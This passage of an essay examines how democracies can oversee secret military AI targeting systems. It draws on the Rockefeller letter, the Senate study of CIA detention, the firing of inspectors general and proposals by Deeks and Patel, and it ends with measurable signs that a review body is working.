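| Staff had too many suggestions to check properly | It added to their workload | Review times and the number of targets per person |

Investigators would also have to work out what would have happened without the software. They could rerun the saved version of the software with a corrected entry, and give the original file to experienced analysts who had not seen its recommendation. If most analysts also approved the target, the software probably made little difference. The department could publish the finding in a few sentences without releasing an image or a target list.

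### How much technical detail the public needs

One view is that the public needs only the rules and the results. Voters can judge a policy on civilian harm and count the dead without understanding a neural network. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) criticises the narrow debate over whether AI mistook a school for a military target, because AI is one part of a larger targeting system. A commander remains responsible for that system whichever part failed. Attention to AI can also distract people. GZERO Media observes that AI is becoming a focus of blame where there is no evidence that anyone used it. Publishing results also helps an enemy much less than publishing a system's error rates in fog.

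Strike results are easy to misread. Suppose an army used to make 200 strikes a week and hit four wrong targets. With new software, it makes 1,000 strikes a week and hits ten wrong targets. Its error rate has halved, from 2 to 1 per cent, but its weekly mistakes have more than doubled. The public needs both numbers, and even then cannot tell whether the software, better intelligence or easier targets lowered the rate.

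The argument for releasing technical detail is that outsiders see results only after people have died, and can't tell from them whether the same fault will recur. If an image model overlooked the school, every unit using that model has the same problem, but if staff ignored a warning, replacing the model would not help. Some operations, such as cyber attacks, may also leave no results that outsiders can see. The public could reasonably ask what role the software played in each serious incident, what its overall error rate is and whether the ministry fixed the fault, while leaving the weights and specific weaknesses to cleared reviewers.

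### Leaks and people who report wrongdoing

When officials release none of this, some insiders leak it, and the damage depends heavily on what they leak. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American airman, was found to have posted documents online that included estimates of when Ukraine would run out of air-defence missiles. An enemy could plan around such a date. By contrast, the general who led the review of Chelsea Manning's much larger 2010 leak testified that he could not point to anyone killed because the files named them. Such a leak can still do harm, because informants may stop talking and officials have to spend months protecting people. Stolen weights or a table of an AI model's weak spots could help an enemy for as long as the model stays in use, but learning that officers spend 20 seconds on each target probably would not help an enemy hide from a drone.

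Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents on drone warfare. According to the documents, nearly nine in ten people killed by airstrikes during a five-month period of one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. In 2021 he received a 45-month prison sentence under the Espionage Act, which does not allow a public-interest defence.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a lawful way to report wrongdoing to Congress but, despite its name, did not forbid retaliation. Later rules do, although staff generally have to take retaliation complaints to inspectors general instead of a court. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed many inspectors general, including the Defense Department's.

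These rules fit some AI problems badly. The 1998 act covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a breach of the law, and excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who finds a forged test report clearly has something to report, but one who thinks operators need a minute to check each target, when the commander allows ten seconds, may be told that this is a difference of opinion.

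Other democracies vary in how they treat people who disclose secrets. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public-interest defence. In 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former military lawyer, to five years and eight months for giving journalists classified documents about the war in Afghanistan. Canada allows a limited public-interest defence for people bound to secrecy who reveal an offence. They must first have reported the offence internally and to a review body, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

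## How cleared review fails and how the failure shows

A democracy that wants secret military AI checked has to rely mostly on people with clearances, because outsiders cannot read the logs and insiders who leak them risk prison. Review by cleared people can fail in at least five ways. Officials may tell reviewers too little to act on. Reviewers may have nobody to explain the technology to them, or no source of facts except the agency under review. They may grow too sympathetic to that agency. The government may also remove reviewers who do the job well.

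### The Rockefeller letter

Senator Jay Rockefeller learned at a meeting with Vice President Dick Cheney on 17 July 2003 that the NSA was eavesdropping on US residents' international communications without court orders. He had been the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since January, but his staff told UPI (2005) that nobody had briefed him on the programme before that day. He wrote to Cheney by hand the same day, according to Media Matters (2006). Emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) quotes his letter, which said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate much less endorse these activities".

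Senator Jay Rockefeller had better access to the eavesdropping programme than almost anyone else in Congress but could do little with it. It reminded him of a data-mining project that the Senate was then trying to defund, but he could not ask an engineer whether the two were alike, or a lawyer whether the eavesdropping was legal. In a passage reproduced by EFF, the journalist James Risen wrote that there was no evidence Cheney ever replied to Rockefeller's letter.

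Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, told reporters that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", according to The Washington Times (2005). Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have kept pressing for wider access or tried to block money for the programme. But to block the money, Rockefeller would have had to persuade colleagues without telling them what it paid for.

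Cheney's answer is more worrying for anyone who relies on secret briefings. In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, he said the letter was written for self-protection and that everyone in the room at the crucial meetings had "signed up" to the programme. He may have meant other meetings. Still, officials who brief a few legislators can later cite silence as approval, even if the legislators did not understand what they heard.

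A senator who watched a demonstration of a targeting system would be in a worse position than Rockefeller, because even an engineer cannot judge such a system without test results and logs. A legislature could count a briefing on military AI as legal notice only if each member may bring a cleared lawyer and a cleared technical specialist. That would add perhaps sixteen people to a briefing for eight. It would increase the risk of a leak, but far more people already work on any such system.

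### What cleared staff found out about CIA detention

The same Senate committee later showed how much cleared staff can find out with enough time and documents. The CIA began secretly detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002. It briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman on the programme until September 2006, when it told the other members a few hours before President George W. Bush made the programme public. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee from 2009, recalled in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014) that at that briefing the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented all the interrogation techniques as minimally harmful.

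In December 2007 The New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. CIA director Michael Hayden told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it could have had the tapes if it had asked, but its members had not known the tapes existed. He offered the CIA's internal cables as a "more than adequate" substitute. Committee staff spent months reading them and found descriptions of brutal, round-the-clock interrogation. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry.

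A small team of staff then went through more than 6.3 million pages. To find out whether coercive interrogation worked, they took 20 successes the CIA had credited to it and checked, by the CIA's own standard, whether the interrogations had produced "otherwise unavailable" information. Feinstein reported that none of the 20 held up. In each case the government already had the information from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played no part, or the plot was not a real threat. Because the examples and the standard were the CIA's own, the agency had less room to complain that they were unfair. Reviewers of a targeting system could likewise sample the strikes credited to it and judge them by the definition of success the ministry used when it asked for funding.

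The inquiry's staff interviewed nobody, which left a serious gap. The Justice Department had widened a criminal investigation of the interrogations in August 2009, so anyone who spoke to the committee might have increased their legal risk, and the CIA would not instruct its employees to take part. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the inquiry for the same reason. Feinstein argued that records made at the time are better evidence than memories ten years later, and her staff could also read interviews that the CIA's inspector general had conducted during the programme. Her argument is a good one for questions about what interrogators did, but it would be weaker for a targeting system, whose log may record that an operator clicked "approve" without recording the reason.

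The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved its *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012. The CIA agreed with some of the study and disputed other important parts, but Senator Dianne Feinstein said the agency's comments led the committee to correct only one bullet point. The public got only the summary, two years later. The full text, more than 6,700 pages, stayed classified, according to the study's 2014 foreword.

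### How the CIA resisted

In earlier inquiries, agencies had sent their documents to the committee's own offices. This time the committee accepted an offer from the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, to provide them at a building the CIA leased in northern Virginia, on a computer network separate from the agency's. Feinstein (2014) said in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech she gave nine months before the summary came out, that the CIA hired contractors to read every page several times before the committee's cleared staff could see it. She said the documents arrived with no index and in no particular order, and the staff had to ask for a search tool.

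In May 2010 the staff noticed that documents had disappeared. CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages from the staff's network in February and another 50 or so in May. They first denied it, then blamed computer contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied this, and the CIA apologised.

That same year the staff came across drafts of an internal CIA review, later known as the Panetta review. Feinstein said these drafts acknowledged significant wrongdoing and supported findings that the CIA later disputed. Most of the drafts disappeared from the network too, so the staff took a printed portion to the committee's safe in the Senate. In January 2014 John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told Feinstein that his personnel had searched the committee's computers, including the committee's own drafts and messages. The CIA's acting general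 counsel then reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and the study mentions him by name more than 1,600 times.

All this is Feinstein's account, and the CIA suspected her staff had obtained the drafts improperly. But in July 2014 the CIA's own inspector general concluded that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's network and that the report of possible crimes was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. A board he appointed later recommended that nobody be disciplined.

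Most reviewers of military AI would also work in the ministry's building and on its computers, so managers could see which files the reviewers opened and work out what they suspected. The committee should therefore control the machine that holds its notes. It should also hash every file on the day it arrives and check the hashes daily, to catch removals sooner than the Senate staff, who did not notice the February removals until May.

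### Sympathy with the agency

It is hard to document that a reviewer has become too sympathetic to the officials she works with, partly because she would probably describe the change as learning. After years among officials whose secrets she may not discuss with anyone else, she can easily start to think that outside critics are ill-informed, and sometimes she will be right. Deeks argues in Just Security that secrecy encourages groupthink and that outsiders with other perspectives and ambitions help to counter it. But outsiders who stay long enough may come to share the group's views.

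Feinstein's record shows how hard it is to judge a cleared reviewer. In 2013, while she was fighting the CIA over its detention programme, she publicly defended the NSA's collection of telephone records. She may have trusted the NSA too much, or she may have judged each programme on its merits.

A reviewer's loyalties at the time of appointment are easier to check. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, an analysis by the campaign group CREW, reports that Chris Fox, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, was previously a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence whose office he was appointed to audit. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general whom President Trump dismissed, said that moving from an administration to independent oversight of it "strains credulity". Platte Moring, the Defense Department's present inspector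 general, was one of its deputy general counsels in Trump's first term. But Moring had support from both parties at his confirmation hearing, according to Government Executive's *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (2026), and a former insider knows where to look for documents. As the lead inspector general for the war in Iran, he must publish regular reports on his office's work, which should give outsiders some evidence of whether he is willing to embarrass former colleagues.

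### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside government departments, where they investigate waste and abuse and report to both the department head and Congress. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes.

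After Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term, Congress amended the law in 2022 to require 30 days' notice to Congress and "detailed and case-specific reasons" for such dismissals, according to Law & Crime. Trump gave neither when he dismissed inspectors general in January 2025. The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Storch and seven others sued.

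Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that the president had obviously broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight fired watchdogs. If she did, she reasoned, Trump could notify Congress and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later, so she found no irreparable harm that would justify an order (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

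That decision, on 29 June 2026, struck down a law that limited a president's reasons for removing officials. Its effect on inspectors general is unclear because the law covering them only requires the president to explain removals in advance. The government argues that even this requirement interferes with the president's constitutional powers. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, and to arrange a conference for late August. If the eight win, they will probably get back pay and a declaration that the president broke the law, but not their old posts.

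Moring took over on 22 December 2025, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025). By then the department had gone eleven months without a Senate-confirmed inspector general, and in that time Hegseth had cut its test office by three quarters. The inspector general's staff kept working, though, and early that December they reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. In May 2026 the office began to evaluate how US Southern Command chooses its targets (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026).

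Outsiders can count the reports that an inspector general's office publishes, but they can't see which investigations an official was too nervous to open. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress that officials there had obstructed an investigation with "unreasonable denials and repeated delays". Trump then put someone else in charge of the office, according to Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026). Acting inspectors general at other agencies presumably noticed, and may now be more reluctant to open investigations.

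By CREW's count, 55 per cent of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant at the end of 2025, including the NSA's. Some had been empty since before Trump took office. His more recent choices look more conventional, since at least two of his three latest nominees as of May 2026 had worked for an inspector general. Greenblatt called the choice of one of them, Don Berthiaume, for the Justice Department "a home run".

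### Deeks and Patel on what to strengthen

Deeks proposes strengthening many checks at once, because she thinks none will be enough alone. In her Just Security article, she suggests a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the one for covert action, and a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Such staff could have given Rockefeller the help he lacked. She also wants lawyers involved before an agency commits to a model, and an interagency review process like those that Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings. Outside government, she would rely partly on her newer secrecy surrogates, such as companies and foreign allies.

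Patel supports much of this, including an expert board with access to secrets, but she doubts the parts that depend on the executive's goodwill. Deeks calls on agencies to practise "radical transparency" about their plans for AI. Patel expects them to prefer secrecy and thinks their explanations could be boilerplate. She would rather have Congress compel disclosure, as it did with the surveillance court's important opinions. She would also have Congress set minimum staffing for agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices, perhaps tie those offices' budgets to what the agency spends on AI, and let their staff report directly to congressional committees.

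Deeks has a good reply in the case of the inspectors general. Congress had required the president to give notice and reasons before removing them. He gave neither, and the court did not reinstate anyone. A legal minimum of ten staff would not help much if the president could replace the person who directs them, but he cannot dismiss an ally or a company's chief executive.

Patel could answer that a president can still punish a company, as Anthropic discovered, and that a company chooses its objections to suit itself. Legal duties also have some value even when a president ignores them. Reyes could call the breach obvious because the statute spelled out what the president had to do, whereas nobody can sue an agency for being less transparent than it promised.

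Deeks has moved towards Patel's view of companies. At a panel on her book in September 2025, she said that technology companies seemed less interested in ethics than when she started writing it, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Anthropic's refusal the following year suggests that her original hope had some basis. Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor on the same panel, questioned her reliance on government lawyers. He said that an intelligence official's job was now to "give the president the intel he wants or be fired".

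Both programmes need Congress to act, and Deeks doubts that it wants to, since both parties regard AI as the key to competition with China. If Congress does act, it will probably find it easier to protect a reviewer's work than her job. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure that Congress sets for agencies. Congress could require open reviews to pass automatically to a career deputy when the head of an office leaves, the department to keep answering requests already made, and the Government Accountability Office to receive a list of them. A president could still dismiss the head of the office, but would gain less by it. The president might also ignore these rules, as he ignored the notice requirement.

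### Signs that a review body is working

People without clearances cannot check a reviewer's findings, but they can look for signs that she was able to do her job. A ministry could publish all six signs in the table without revealing how any weapon works. Each can be gamed, sometimes by the ministry and sometimes by reviewers who want to look effective.

| Sign | How to game it | What to publish as well |
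|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | Reviewers ask only for what they expect to get, or officials never formally refuse | Unanswered requests, and the refusals that reviewers think mattered most |
| Days until access | Officials count only the requests they have completed, or hand over files that nobody can search | The age of the oldest open request |
| Posts filled | The government appoints allies, or people without the right skills | Each person's field and last employer, and how long the post was empty |
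| Systems changed or stopped | The ministry counts trivial changes, or "stops" a system it was already retiring | Whether the reviewers asked for the change, and whether a new test shows that it worked |
| Dissents recorded | The government appoints people who already agree, or members stage minor disagreements | The dissenters' reasons, in their own words |
| Advice followed | Reviewers give easy advice, or the ministry accepts it and does nothing | What the ministry had completed a year later |

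The number of refusals is particularly easy to misread. The CIA gave the Senate inquiry millions of pages, so its refusal rate per page would have been very low, but it refused to hand over the final version of the Panetta review, perhaps the most revealing document.

Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose a committee makes 100 requests. The ministry answers 90 of them in two days each and leaves the other ten, all for strike logs, unanswered for a year. It can truthfully report an average of two days for completed requests. If it included the open requests at their current age, the average would be (90 × 2 + 10 × 365) ÷ 100 = 38.3 days, but the median would still be two. Only the age of the oldest open request would show the year-long wait.

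Some signs of failure are ambiguous even when nobody is manipulating them. A committee that never stops a system may be timid, or the ministry may have good systems. A unanimous committee may have seen overwhelming evidence. Several signs together are more worrying, for example when a committee with no machine learning specialist reports no refusals, no dissents and no changes to any system in three years.

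None of the six signs directly measures whether reviewers notice faults. An audit office could test this by planting some. It might mislabel 20 of the 2,000 images in a test set, or change the software version on a few log entries, count how many of the errors the committee reports, and only then tell the committee about the rest. The ministry could rig this test too, by tipping off the committee or making the errors obvious. The auditors should therefore choose the errors themselves, model them on faults that earlier reviews missed, and tell nobody in the ministry which files they altered.
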